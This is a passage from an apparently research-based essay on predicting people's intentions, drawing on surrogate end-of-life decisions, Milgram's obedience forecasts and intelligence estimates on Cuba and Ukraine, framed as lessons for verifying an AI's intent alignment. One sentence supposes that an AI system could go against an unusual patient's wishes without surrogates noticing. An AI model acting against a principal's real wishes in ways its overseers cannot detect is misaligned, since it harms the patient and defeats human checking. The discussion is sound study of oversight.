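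Studies of more detailed conversations partly support him. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, list a 1998 study of 300 pairs in which the odds of a correct prediction were nearly twice as high if the patient had spoken in detail with the surrogate about end-of-life care. In a smaller study from 1997, surrogates who had heard the patient discuss her values with a researcher predicted better than those who had not. But in a later survey of 2,750 couples, discussion made people less likely to say they didn't know, but no less likely to be wrong. The couples in Eyal and colleagues' experiment learned little beyond the statements they had asked about. A conversation about "not wanting to be a vegetable" may similarly teach the husband nothing about the patient's wishes on antibiotics.

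In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) compared what 667 people in Switzerland aged 50 or over believed about their partners' wishes with what the partners reported. Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% were right. Some of the low scores look worse than they are, because eleven questions used a four-point scale of importance and only an exact match counted as right. When Meier and colleagues accepted any answer on the correct side of the scale, the average number of right answers rose from 5.1 to 8.6 out of 11. Even then, 42% of respondents were wrong about whether choosing where to die mattered to their partner.

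More than 80% of the respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. On the three treatment questions, those who claimed to know their partner's wishes very well averaged about half a correct answer more than those who said they knew them badly or not at all. Part of that difference may arise because the survey let people answer "I have no idea" and counted this as a miss.

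### Surrogates against the base rate

We can judge these scores by comparing them with how often the most common answer would have been right. In the Swiss survey, 94.6% of respondents would forgo life-prolonging measures if they lost the capacity to decide and doctors thought it unlikely to return. A stranger who gave that answer for everybody would be right about 95% of the time. The partners were right 81.3% of the time and wrong 8.4% of the time, and the remaining 10% or so said they had no idea. Leaving out those who had no idea raises the partners' score to 91%, which is still lower than the stranger's.

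The other two treatment questions divided people more. In their current state of health, 63.3% of respondents wanted resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped, and 59.1% would accept reduced awareness to escape unbearable symptoms. The stranger would be right about 61% of the time on these two questions. The partners' average score on all three treatment questions was 1.9 out of 3, which implies that they were right about 54% of the time on these two, but many of them had said they had no idea. Among those who gave an answer, about 65% were right, which is a tenth of the way from the stranger's 61% to 100%. Even this small advantage is probably overstated, since people are more likely to give an answer when their partner is easy to predict.

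These estimates are rough because the published average is rounded. Averages also don't show how often partners recognised the one in twenty people who wanted life-prolonging measures, although these people have the most to lose from a wrong prediction.

A study of stroke treatment comes closer to showing this. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013), Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues interviewed 200 emergency department patients and the relative or friend each chose as surrogate. None of the patients had come in with a stroke, but they imagined having one and made four choices. The third column below is derived from the patients' answers.

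| Choice | Surrogates right | Always naming the commonest answer | Surrogates' certainty (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 8.4 |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 8.0 |
| The drug or a trial that assigns treatments at fixed odds | 74% | 78.5% | 7.8 |
| The drug or a trial whose odds shift towards the treatment that is doing better | 49% | 58% | 7.5 |

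For every choice, the surrogates were less accurate than if they had always guessed the more common answer. Across the first three choices, patients gave the less common answer 67 times, and their surrogates predicted it in 12 of those cases. The surrogates also predicted it 31 times for patients who had given the common answer. They were therefore wrong in 31 of the 43 cases, nearly three quarters, in which they predicted that a patient would differ from the majority.

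The surrogates did know something about the individual patients. In each of those three choices, patients whose surrogates had predicted the less common answer gave it more often than patients in general. But the numbers are small, and a surrogate's prediction was too weak as evidence to outweigh the base rate, much as the detour round the wall was when hardly anyone was going to the station.

The comparison is unfair to the surrogates in one way, because the stranger in these calculations knows in advance how the group answered and the surrogates did not. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same three researchers as the 2006 review, avoids this problem by using a crude rule based on published research, including opinion polls. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being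 able to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates facing the same scenarios were right in 78.4%. Both figures are higher than the 68% in the review, probably because the scenarios that the rule could handle were easier.

Other researchers found much the same with older patients. Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000), in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, asked 401 outpatients about four treatments in nine illnesses. The surrogates they had chosen predicted their choices no better than a model based on the most common preference. Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002), in *Predicting Elderly Outpatients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, found that such a model was more accurate than surrogates, although some of the most common preferences changed during the two-year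 study.

The surrogates' accuracy depends heavily on how far patients agree with one another. Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014), in *Surrogate Decision Making*, gave 24 scenarios to 64 Swiss families and randomly assigned one member of each to play the patient. The families' predictions were right 85% of the time in scenarios where more than two thirds of the patients wanted treatment, 70% where more than two thirds refused it, and 60% where opinion was more evenly split. In the more evenly split scenarios, family groups that decided by discussion or by vote clearly did better than chance, but individual surrogates could not reliably tell the patients who wanted treatment from those who didn't.

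High stakes alone therefore don't make people's wishes impossible to predict. Nearly all the surrogates in the stroke study correctly predicted that the patient would want the drug, a decision that could save or end her life, because almost everyone wants it. This supports the part of the reply from everyday life about shared priors, but gives little support to the idea that people can see how one person's wishes differ from the norm. Surrogates would therefore often fail to notice if an AI system treated an unusual patient the way most patients want to be treated.

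### Projection and other errors

Surrogates often replace the patient's wishes with their own. *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (Moorman, Hauser and Carr, 2007) shows this in the survey of 2,750 couples that Clayton and colleagues mention. The couples were in their mid-sixties and came from a general study of Wisconsin high-school graduates. A statistical model separated how much each prediction reflected the spouse's actual preference from how much it reflected the predictor's own. The predictors' own preferences had an effect whether they were husbands or wives, whether or not the couple had discussed the matter, and whether or not the spouse was seriously ill.

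Moorman and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The teacher's husband may assume that his wife wants what he wants, since they have agreed about so much else. Psychologists call this assumed similarity, and it gives the right answer whenever the couple do agree. Or he may misjudge what he himself would want in a coma, because a healthy person finds it hard to set aside his present wishes when he imagines being ill. He then assumes she would want the same. This second error is called projection bias, and knowing his wife better would not correct it.

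Surrogates can also confuse what the patient wants with what they want for the patient. Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, looked only at surrogates who had wrongly predicted the wishes of seriously ill patients. Of the 144 who were wrong about resuscitation, 62.5% had predicted what they themselves wanted for the patient. Of the 294 who were wrong about whether the patient would rather extend life or relieve pain, 88.4% had predicted their own preference. Because each question had two options, some of these matches would occur by chance, so the 62.5% is much weaker evidence of projection than the 88.4%.

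People who decide for a patient sometimes go against what they believe the patient wants. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people what chance of recovery they would need to accept a burdensome treatment. The participants predicted that their partners would choose much as they would themselves. But when deciding for their partner, they accepted treatment at a chance of recovery about five percentage points lower than they thought the partner would. Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) found in an experimental survey that people were more likely to ignore a patient's wishes about life-extending treatment when the patient had dementia. In both studies, people departed from a wish that they had predicted or that the researchers had told them about, so their choices are little evidence of how hard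 it is to know what a patient wants.

Wendler thought surrogates had the most trouble with scenarios that radically changed the patient's mental state. They easily predict that a healthy 50-year-old with pneumonia would accept a respirator if she were going to recover, but they do worse if she has Alzheimer's disease. Some of the studies that Clayton and colleagues list fit this pattern. In one, surrogates predicted the patient's wishes correctly 51% of the time for the patient's current health and 36% of the time for a severe stroke with coma. But they were right only 30% of the time for cancer, so the change in mental state cannot be the whole explanation.

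The Wisconsin couples show the opposite pattern. They were wrong 13% of the time about a spouse who could barely speak, walk or recognise others, and 26% of the time about one who was mentally intact but in severe and constant pain. The most likely reason is that people agree more about the first case. Polls that Shalowitz and colleagues cite suggest that most Americans consider a permanent inability to reason, remember or communicate no better than death, but people may differ more about how much pain they would bear to stay alive. If so, a changed mental state makes someone's wishes hard to predict mainly when people disagree about living in that state.

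### When there is no settled wish to predict

Some bioethicists object that these studies count surrogates as wrong about preferences the patients never had. Wendler himself says that people are unsure what they would want if they had Alzheimer's disease. Moorman and colleagues suggest that many people have only abstract preferences until a serious illness forces them to think concretely. The teacher may have wanted "a dignified death" all her life without deciding whether antibiotics were compatible with it. In that case, she had no settled intention about antibiotics for her husband to misread.

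Studies of this kind can easily miss patients who have no preference. Bryant and colleagues gave their patients no way to say they were undecided, so anyone without a view had to invent one. Many may have done so when choosing between the drug and the adaptive trial with shifting odds, since few people in an emergency department will have thought about such trials before. That could explain why surrogates predicted this choice no better than chance. But the patients rated their confidence in it at 7.8 out of 10, barely below the 8.0 for the choice between the drug and no treatment. Either they had formed a real preference within minutes, or people feel sure of answers they have just made up.

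Some people rejected life-prolonging measures but wanted resuscitation, and Meier and colleagues see this as another sign of unsettled wishes. The answers may be consistent, though, because the resuscitation question was about a cardiac arrest in the person's current health, while the other was about a loss of capacity that doctors thought would probably last.

Unsettled wishes probably cannot explain most of the errors. Suppose that a fifth of the patients' answers in the 2006 review were as random as coin tosses. Surrogates would get half of those wrong whatever they did, which accounts for 10 of the 32 percentage points of error. The other 22 points would still be mistakes about patients who had a preference. Random answers would have to make up 64% of the total to explain all the errors. In the Wisconsin survey, only 4% to 7% of people volunteered that they didn't know what they wanted.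 The true share is surely higher, since people without a view often pick an answer anyway, but 4% to 7% is far below 64%.

Even a settled answer to a hypothetical question may be a poor guide to what the patient would want in the actual situation. A healthy woman who imagines a coma is as prone to projection bias as her husband. If he predicts that she would find life in a wheelchair worth living, and she says she wouldn't, researchers would count his prediction as wrong, although he may have the better idea of how she would feel. Real decisions could also go worse than the studies suggest. Shalowitz and colleagues point out that stress and sorrow may impair surrogates' reasoning, and that surrogates may struggle to follow the medical facts.

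Some patients do have a settled wish about who should decide for them. When Frey and colleagues asked 618 people how they would want an unavoidable treatment decision made, a surrogate chosen by the patient came first, followed by the family acting together. A statistical rule based on similar patients came last, even though such rules predict patients' wishes about as well as relatives do. Wendler, Wesley and colleagues surveyed 1,169 patients for *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions*. Of the 229 who had already named a surrogate, 78.2% wanted that person to decide.

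These answers don't show how the patients wanted the surrogate to decide. Some may have chosen a husband or daughter because they expected that person to predict their wishes accurately. Others, Moorman and colleagues note, appoint a surrogate because they would rather not make the decision themselves. The newsletter article describes a study at Johns Hopkins in which some patients wanted the surrogate to follow their wishes closely, while others wanted the family to do what seemed best at the time. Neither source establishes how many people would leave the decision to others. According to *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, earlier research found that patients strongly support software that predicts their wishes, which suggests that many care about accuracy.

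If the teacher had told her husband, "You decide, I trust you," he would be doing what she wanted even if he chose a different treatment than she would have. A study that scored his prediction of her answer about antibiotics would be measuring a match she had decided not to insist on. *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making* (2009) draws a related distinction between surrogates who report what the patient wanted and those who make their own decision. A doctor cannot tell from the husband's answer alone which he is doing, but the teacher could have said in advance which she wanted. At the time of the 2006 review, Maryland was revising its forms for written instructions so that people could state whether their relatives should follow the instructions literally or use their own judgment.

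## Predicting obedience in Milgram's experiment

The psychologist Stanley Milgram compared predictions with what people actually did in a situation new to nearly all of them, whereas studies of surrogates compare predictions with what a patient says she would want in an imagined case. Before his experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s, Milgram asked people to forecast how far others would go in giving painful electric shocks to a stranger, and the forecasts were badly wrong.

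*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version of the experiment. Forty men from the New Haven area, including postal clerks, teachers and salesmen, came to Yale for what they thought was a study of memory. A rigged draw made each of them the "teacher" and a mild-mannered accountant, who was working for Milgram, the "learner". The learner sat strapped to a chair in the next room. The teacher read out a memory test and had to give a shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". The teacher did not know that the learner received no real shocks.

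At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. Whenever the teacher balked, the experimenter told him to go on, using up to four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused, the session ended. He faced no penalty for refusing and kept his $4.50 either way.

### Forecasts and results

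Milgram gave 14 Yale seniors, all studying psychology, a detailed description of the experiment and asked them to predict how far 100 Americans of various occupations, aged 20 to 50, would go. Their estimates of how many would reach 450 volts ranged from 0 to 3 and averaged 1.2. Milgram also asked his colleagues informally, and most thought that few people, if any, would go past the switches marked "Very Strong Shock", which end at 240 volts. In the experiment, all 40 men went to at least 300 volts, and 26 (65%) went to 450.

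Psychiatrists did no better at predicting the results of a version in which the learner shouts through the wall and, at 150 volts, demands to be let out. According to Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience*, they predicted that most people would stop by 150 volts, 4% would reach 300 and about one in a thousand would reach 450. In fact, 25 of 40 participants (62.5%) reached 450 volts. Students, academics and middle-class adults made much the same predictions.

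Anyone using these forecasts would have guessed that each participant would stop before the end. That guess was right for 14 of the 40 men in the 1963 experiment, which is worse than tossing a coin. The forecasters' agreement was no sign of accuracy. They seem to have had the same priors, as people do according to the reply from everyday life, but here those priors led nearly all of them to the same mistake.

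### Doubts about the experiment

The forecasters were wrong only if the participants faced the situation that the forecasters had read about, and some participants may not have believed the shocks were real. When Milgram asked the men how painful the last few shocks had been for the learner, their average answer was 13.4 out of 14. About a year later he sent participants a questionnaire. Three quarters said they had believed the shocks were painful, and about a fifth said they had seriously doubted it. In the version with shouting, 58% of the believers had obeyed to the end, slightly below the rate for all participants.

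Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, are less confident. They point to apparent scepticism among many participants, and Milgram's notes suggest that some versions were hard to take seriously. But obedient participants had a motive to claim afterwards that they had seen through the trick, so these claims may exaggerate how many did. The forecasts were also too low for disbelief to explain the whole error. Even if half of the 26 obedient men had known the shocks were fake, the other 13 would be about a third of the sample, more than ten times the highest student forecast.

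The doubts about Milgram's records matter more for this comparison. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four set phrases, in ways that Haslam and colleagues think probably affected how many shocks people gave. The forecasters presumably imagined an experimenter who kept to the script, so some of their error, though nobody can say how much, may come from a description that understated the pressure.

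Ethics committees no longer allow the full procedure, but researchers have repeated part of it. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) stopped at the tenth switch, or 150 volts, and told participants at least three times that they could leave and keep their pay. Of the 40 people who only tested the learner, as in Milgram's version, 36 went to 150 volts, compared with 31 of the 40 who had first taught him the material, a difference that could be due to chance. These results make it unlikely that Milgram's participants were unusually compliant in the early stages, but they can't retest the psychiatrists' forecast, since the psychiatrists expected most refusals to come by about 150 volts.

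### The weight of the situation

Milgram also asked 110 people how they themselves would behave, and all of them expected to stop at some point. They cited their compassion, their dislike of seeing people suffer, or the learner's right to leave. Milgram concluded that people expect behaviour to follow from a person's character and values, and give little weight to the situation. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error.

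As Milgram acknowledges, the forecasters might simply have found it hard to imagine the laboratory from a written description. But people who watched through one-way mirrors and knew the full set-up also expected less obedience than they saw. Milgram gives no figures for these observers, so this is weaker evidence than the written forecasts. It still suggests that observers can know the details of a situation and predict behaviour wrongly because they give those details too little weight.

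Changing those details had very large effects. Haslam and colleagues combined data from 21 versions of the experiment, including those below. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% went to 450 volts.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switches while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Learner only pounds on the wall (1963) | 26 of 40 |
| Learner shouts from the next room | 25 of 40 |
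| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and can be reached only by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

The famous 65% is only one of these results, but it is the one the students were trying to predict, and even the overall rate of 43.6% is far above anything they expected. The variation is a bigger problem for a verifier who has learned from Milgram that most people obey. If he predicts that someone whose colleagues have just refused will obey, he will be wrong about nine times in ten.

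It is also not obvious which details matter. Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of moving the experiment from prestigious Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport once they accounted for other differences between versions, though textbooks emphasize this change. One of the strongest effects, which textbooks rarely mention, was the drop in obedience when the experimenter gave no explicit order to increase the shocks. Even a complete list of such effects would leave a lot unexplained, because 26 of the 40 men in the 1963 experiment obeyed and 14 refused in the same situation.

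Knowing Milgram's results improves people's forecasts of others but not of themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski (2017), in *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm*, showed 564 Poles a six-minute video that described the procedure without the results. On average, respondents guessed that the average person would stop at 182 volts and that they would stop at 102 themselves. The men in the 1963 experiment stopped at 405 on average. The 89 respondents who already knew of the experiment guessed 203 volts for the average person, while the rest guessed 161. For themselves, the two groups guessed 111 and 94, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

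Grzyb and Dolinski's survey did not measure behavior, but it can be roughly compared with their later experiment, also in Poland. The respondents guessed that the average Pole would stop at about 170 volts, which is compatible with the experiment's result that most participants reached 150. The respondents' guesses about themselves look too low. The comparison can't show more than that, because different people took part in the survey and the experiment, and an average gives little information about how many respondents expected to stop before 150 volts.

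Observers may be better at ranking situations by how much obedience they produce than at predicting how many people will obey in each. Grzyb and Dolinski describe a study in which people read about different versions of Milgram's experiment and estimated how much a participant would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience tended to be higher in versions where they thought he would identify with the experimenter. Some of these judges were social psychologists, who probably knew the results, so this is only modest evidence of foresight. A verifier could still use this skill if he had a reliable obedience rate for one version to start from.

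### What the participants wanted

The forecasters may have understood fairly well what the participants wanted, even though they failed to predict what the participants would do. Many of the men sweated, trembled and dug their fingernails into their flesh. One observer saw a businessman push his fist into his forehead and mutter, "Oh God, let's stop it", but the man obeyed to the end. Milgram judged from such remarks and behaviour that participants were often acting against their own values. Some tried to help the learner without openly disobeying, for example by stressing the right answer as they read out the choices.

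The last row of the table supports this reading. When participants could choose the voltage, 1 in 40 (2.5%) went to the maximum. A forecast of 1.2%, which the students gave, would have been a good one for that version. The students had apparently predicted what people do when they follow their own inclinations and overlooked the effect of an order. The result shows that hardly anyone wanted to hurt the learner for its own sake, but not how strongly the others wanted to stop once an experimenter was urging them on.

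Fear of a confrontation may have outweighed the participants' wish to spare the learner. To leave, a participant usually had to tell the experimenter directly that he would not go on, and Milgram noticed that people dreaded seeming arrogant or rude. According to figures that Grzyb and Dolinski cite, an average of 54.6% of participants went to the end in versions where stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter, compared with 11.3% in versions where it did not. If this explanation is right, the forecasters knew that the men would want to stop, but underestimated how much they would want to avoid a confrontation.

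A rival explanation is that participants identified with science and thought the experiment justified the learner's pain. *Engaged followership and toxic science* cites interviews in which 11 of 46 participants said, without prompting, that they had continued because they were convinced the experiment was important. On this view, the forecasters did misread an intention, because they never considered that someone might press the switches to further a cause.

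Grzyb and Dolinski consider the support for this view very weak. They cite research in which people obeyed just as often when the task was a commercial marketing test, and they suspect that participants who spoke of science afterwards were protecting their self-esteem. They also argue that the participants' distress does not fit the idea of willing followers. This is less convincing, since people can be committed to a goal and still hate what they must do to reach it. The interviews are consistent with a mixture of motives, with perhaps a quarter of the men serving science and many of the rest unable to bring themselves to walk out.

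Milgram came to believe that the men had entered an "agentic state", in which a person carries out an authority's wishes and no longer feels fully responsible for what he does. If so, the experimenter's intentions would explain the shocks better than the participants' own. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* calls this account increasingly unconvincing, while Grzyb and Dolinski defend it. They admit that when participants later divided responsibility for the learner's suffering, the obedient ones gave the experimenter only slightly more than themselves. But these later answers may not reflect what the men felt while giving the shocks.

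To predict what a participant would do, a verifier would have needed to know the base rate for that version of the experiment, or a very similar one, but not his motives. Motives do matter when checking intent alignment. Suppose a participant had handed the switches to an AI assistant and told it to do as he would want. An assistant that went to 450 volts would have done what he was likely to do himself. If his motive was to serve science, it would also have done what he wanted. But if he only dreaded an argument with the experimenter, an assistant that stopped when the learner pounded on the wall would have served him far better.

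The verifier would therefore have needed to know what the participant was putting ahead of the learner's comfort, and whether he would still have done so if he could have left without a confrontation. Pressing the switches doesn't show whether he was trying to avoid a confrontation, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect. A better test would be to give him a way to stop without one and see whether he took it.

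Asking a participant beforehand what he would do might also help the verifier, even though people predict their own obedience badly. If he says he would stop at 100 volts, he is probably wrong about what he will do in the laboratory. He may still be accurately reporting what he would want an assistant to do in his place, unless he is only describing the person he would like to be.

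## Estimating what foreign leaders intend: Cuba in 1962 and Ukraine in 2022

Unlike Milgram's participants, a government preparing a military surprise has a plan to hide, and foreign intelligence services spend a great deal of money and skill trying to uncover it. Their record shows how well a determined verifier can discover a concealed intention. In September 1962, American analysts judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, though the first missiles had probably already arrived. In the winter of 2021–22, American and British services correctly warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, while some French, German and Ukrainian officials doubted the warnings.

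### The estimate of September 1962

Soviet arms deliveries to Cuba rose steeply in the summer of 1962. Fidel Castro's government had defeated an invasion by US-backed exiles at the Bay of Pigs the year before and feared another. On 29 August an American U-2 spy plane photographed anti-aircraft missile sites in the west of the island. Three weeks later the heads of the US intelligence agencies approved *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), or SNIE 85-3-62, a CIA estimate of what the Soviet Union was doing there.

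The estimators believed that Soviet leaders mainly wanted to protect Castro from an American attempt to overthrow him. They thought medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but that putting them there would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and far riskier than anything the Soviets had yet been willing to do. They thought even a submarine base was more likely.

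*CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962), an internal review from that November, quotes more of the estimators' reasoning. The Soviet Union had never stationed such missiles abroad, even in its satellite states. Its leaders might like to defy the United States, but they would almost certainly see that a missile base in Cuba would provoke a dangerous reaction. It would also conflict with their efforts to win over Latin America by political means. The estimators thought Moscow had probably not decided what else to send, and would test American reactions as it went along.

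The estimators assumed that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would choose a sensible way to reach his goal. They worked out what he stood to lose with each option and ruled out the most dangerous one. None of the agencies dissented. Baker and colleagues found that people reasoned in much the same way about a dot in a maze.

### McCone's suspicion

The director of the CIA, John McCone, disagreed, but he was on the French Riviera at the time and had to argue by cable. He had been raising the possibility of medium-range missiles since 10 August, and *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31* lists his warnings. He could see no reason to build such an expensive air defence around Cuba except to hide something, and he suggested that the Soviets meant to bring in missiles once American planes could no longer fly over. The estimators replied that the air defences had more reasonable explanations.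 On 20 September, after reading their conclusions, McCone cabled that Moscow might take an unexpected risk to get a missile base in Cuba, because the base would give it a strong bargaining position elsewhere.

McCone seems to have relied partly on what he knew of American missiles abroad. According to Lehman, he pointed out in August that Moscow could cite the American missiles in Italy and Turkey to justify putting its own in Cuba. In September he remembered visiting American-made missiles in Britain and Italy, which helped him picture how quickly a Soviet crew could set one up.

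McCone was right, but his evidence was weaker than his success suggests. The Soviet Union was already supplying anti-aircraft missiles to Indonesia, Egypt and Iraq, where there were no nuclear weapons for them to hide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before anyone saw the air defences in Cuba, the chance that Moscow secretly planned to put nuclear missiles there was 5%. Suppose also that Moscow would certainly build air defences if it had such a plan, and would build them half the time if it didn't. Seeing them should then raise the chance of a plan to about 10%. That is too low to predict that missiles were coming, but a 10% chance of nuclear missiles near Florida is a very good reason to take more photographs, which McCone also urged.

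### Why the photographs came late

The CIA had plenty of eyewitness reports, but nearly all were wrong. Lehman counted 211 pre-1962 reports of missile-related activity in Cuba, and every one was false or a misinterpretation of something else. From August 1962, analysts had to check any report of a missile base against aerial photographs before publishing it.

Meanwhile, officials had become nervous about the flights. One U-2 had strayed over the Soviet island of Sakhalin on 30 August, and another was lost over China on 8 September. At a White House meeting on 10 September, officials limited the next flights to the edges of Cuba and quick crossings that avoided known anti-aircraft sites. The first large pieces of missile equipment had probably landed two or three days before the meeting. The equipment reached its site near San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, around 17 September.

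Agents and refugees had seen the convoys, but their reports took days or weeks to reach Washington. By about 1 October, analysts had identified the San Cristóbal area as suspicious, and on 14 October a U-2 photographed it. The CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962), written a few days later, lists two sites with eight launchers and sixteen missiles, which had a range of 1,020 nautical miles (about 1,900 km). The photographs ended the argument over whether Khrushchev would send missiles to Cuba, but they did not show his reasons for sending them.

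### Kent's defence

Sherman Kent, who headed the board that drafted the estimate, argues in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that no method could reliably have predicted what Khrushchev did. A later review of more than a thousand reports found only eight that pointed to strategic missiles. Kent thought two or three of them deserved attention, and none had arrived by 19 September.

Kent thinks a foreign leader is fairly easy to predict if he is sane, has to discuss the decision with advisers, knows his country's interests and is well informed. When a leader departs sharply from normal behaviour, estimators will probably get him wrong every time. "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake," Kent writes. He takes some comfort from having correctly judged the American reaction, which Khrushchev misjudged.

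Much of this is fair. The deployment depended on secrecy, yet the historian Freedman notes in a book review that Soviet leaders gave no serious thought to whether they could maintain it. According to HistoryNet, Khrushchev ignored a warning from his colleague Anastas Mikoyan that Cuba's palm trees would not conceal the missiles. Anyone in Washington would have found it hard to deduce a plan with such an obvious flaw.

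But Kent's defence has weak points, the first being that the claim about Soviet practice was false. *Contemporary History*, a translated article from the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, describes how Soviet missile units moved to East Germany from December 1958 and received nuclear warheads in April 1959. The CIA had a hint of this. An article preserved by News Sniffer mentions a secret CIA report of August 1960 titled "Possible Shyster Missile Base in East Germany", Shyster being NATO's name for the missile. If the estimators had known, they could not have called Soviet missiles in Cuba unprecedented, though they might still have called them unlikely, since putting missiles in East Germany was much less provocative.

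Newer evidence also suggested that Moscow had become bolder. In the summer of 1962, during Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands over West New Guinea, Soviet crews took six submarines on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command. Lehman thinks the estimators gave too little weight to the speed of the deliveries to Cuba and to the probability that Soviet personnel were manning the new sites. He calls their judgment of how much risk Moscow would accept "gravely in error".

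Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, identifies a more basic mistake, the estimators' assumption that Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro. Kent's article gives no sign that anyone checked this. In effect, the estimators expected Khrushchev to reason like a Western decision-maker. He actually believed that the missiles, once operational, would deter Washington from acting against them.

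Smith adds that Khrushchev feared an American invasion of Cuba, and that the missiles' wider strategic value seems to have been secondary for him. If so, the estimators largely understood his goal but were wrong about what he thought would achieve it. Kent nearly concedes this when he says they did not consider that Moscow might see long-range missiles as a stronger deterrent. Khrushchev's own account of his motives, published by the Cold War International History Project (2024), dates from 30 October 1962, when he had already agreed to withdraw the missiles and had good reason to present them as a successful defence of Cuba.

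Kent distinguishes facts that somebody knows from decisions that nobody has yet made, and only the latter are unknowable in principle. The estimators were also wrong to think that Moscow's plans for Cuba were still partly undecided. Bunk's *Blundering on the Brink* recounts how a Soviet marshal disguised as an agricultural expert put Khrushchev's proposal to Castro seven weeks before a July 1962 survey of the island. The intention was therefore more than three months old when the estimators described it as probably unsettled.

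Kent also answers critics who said his staff should have put themselves in the Soviet leaders' place. He says, with some irritation, that they always tried to. He recalls a service that hired former Communists to play the Kremlin, who produced perfect Marxist solutions that no actual Soviet leader would have considered. Eyal and colleagues found in experiments that imagining another person's perspective did not improve accuracy, which gives Kent some support.

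Kent's defence works better against the complaint that the estimators failed to predict the missiles than against the complaint that they were too sure. Estimators can allow for the chance that a leader will blunder, even if they can't foresee the particular blunder. Kent feared that listing every worst case would frighten policymakers or teach them to stop listening, but he could have given one dangerous possibility a probability without listing them all. The overconfidence may have done little harm, since Lehman found no evidence that the estimate influenced later decisions about flights.

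### The invasion that seemed too foolish

Sixty years later, before Russia invaded Ukraine, American services had much better evidence of what was coming. According to the *Washington Post*'s *Road to War* (Harris, DeYoung and colleagues, 2022), President Biden's advisers told him in October 2021 that Russia was planning to attack from several directions, take Kyiv within days and remove President Zelensky. They had satellite images, intercepted communications and human sources. In January, the British Foreign Office publicly accused Moscow of planning to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv, and named a candidate. By mid-February, according to RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, American agencies had intelligence that Russian commanders had received orders to proceed.

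Other governments could see the troops but did not draw the same conclusion. Russia had massed forces near Ukraine the previous spring and then announced a withdrawal, so the build-up could have been another attempt to extract concessions. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the Americans had been right. French services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave by road. The false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had also made European officials wary of conclusions whose sources they could not examine.

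It is harder to know what Ukraine's leaders believed. Ukrainian officials argued that the Russian force was too small to occupy the country, and in January Zelensky complained that Western warnings were spreading panic. But in August he told the *Washington Post* that openly preparing people for war would have cost the economy $7 billion a month. He had a reason to sound calmer than he was, so his public statements are poor evidence of what he privately expected.

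The French were right about how hard the war would be for Russia. A former senior intelligence official quoted in The Intercept (2022) said the CIA got this badly wrong: "They thought Russia would win right away." Russia's security service, the FSB, made the same mistake. *Russia's Spies Misread Ukraine and Misled Kremlin as War Loomed* describes its belief that a rapid assault on Kyiv would topple the government within days. So French analysts may have misjudged Putin's decision partly because they understood the war better than he did. Predicting what a sensible leader would do requires knowing what he believes, and an observer who assumes the leader knows the facts will go wrong whenever the leader is badly informed. Kent's estimators made a similar mistake when they assumed Khrushchev understood American opinion as they did.

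### Plans, orders and decisions

In both cases, direct evidence was a better guide to the leader's intentions than reasoning about what a sensible leader would do. Not every spy's report is better than an argument, as the 211 false alarms from Cuba show. The useful evidence was hard to fake or came from several independent sources. But these are two famous cases, and nobody has counted how often intelligence services obtained a genuine plan that was never carried out.

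Armed forces prepare many such plans. In 1962 the Pentagon had detailed plans for invading Cuba. A Soviet spy who copied them would have had excellent direct evidence of an invasion, but Kennedy never ordered one. A plan shows what a leader wants to be able to do. Orders to commanders are stronger evidence that the leader has decided to do it, because they start actions that are hard to reverse.

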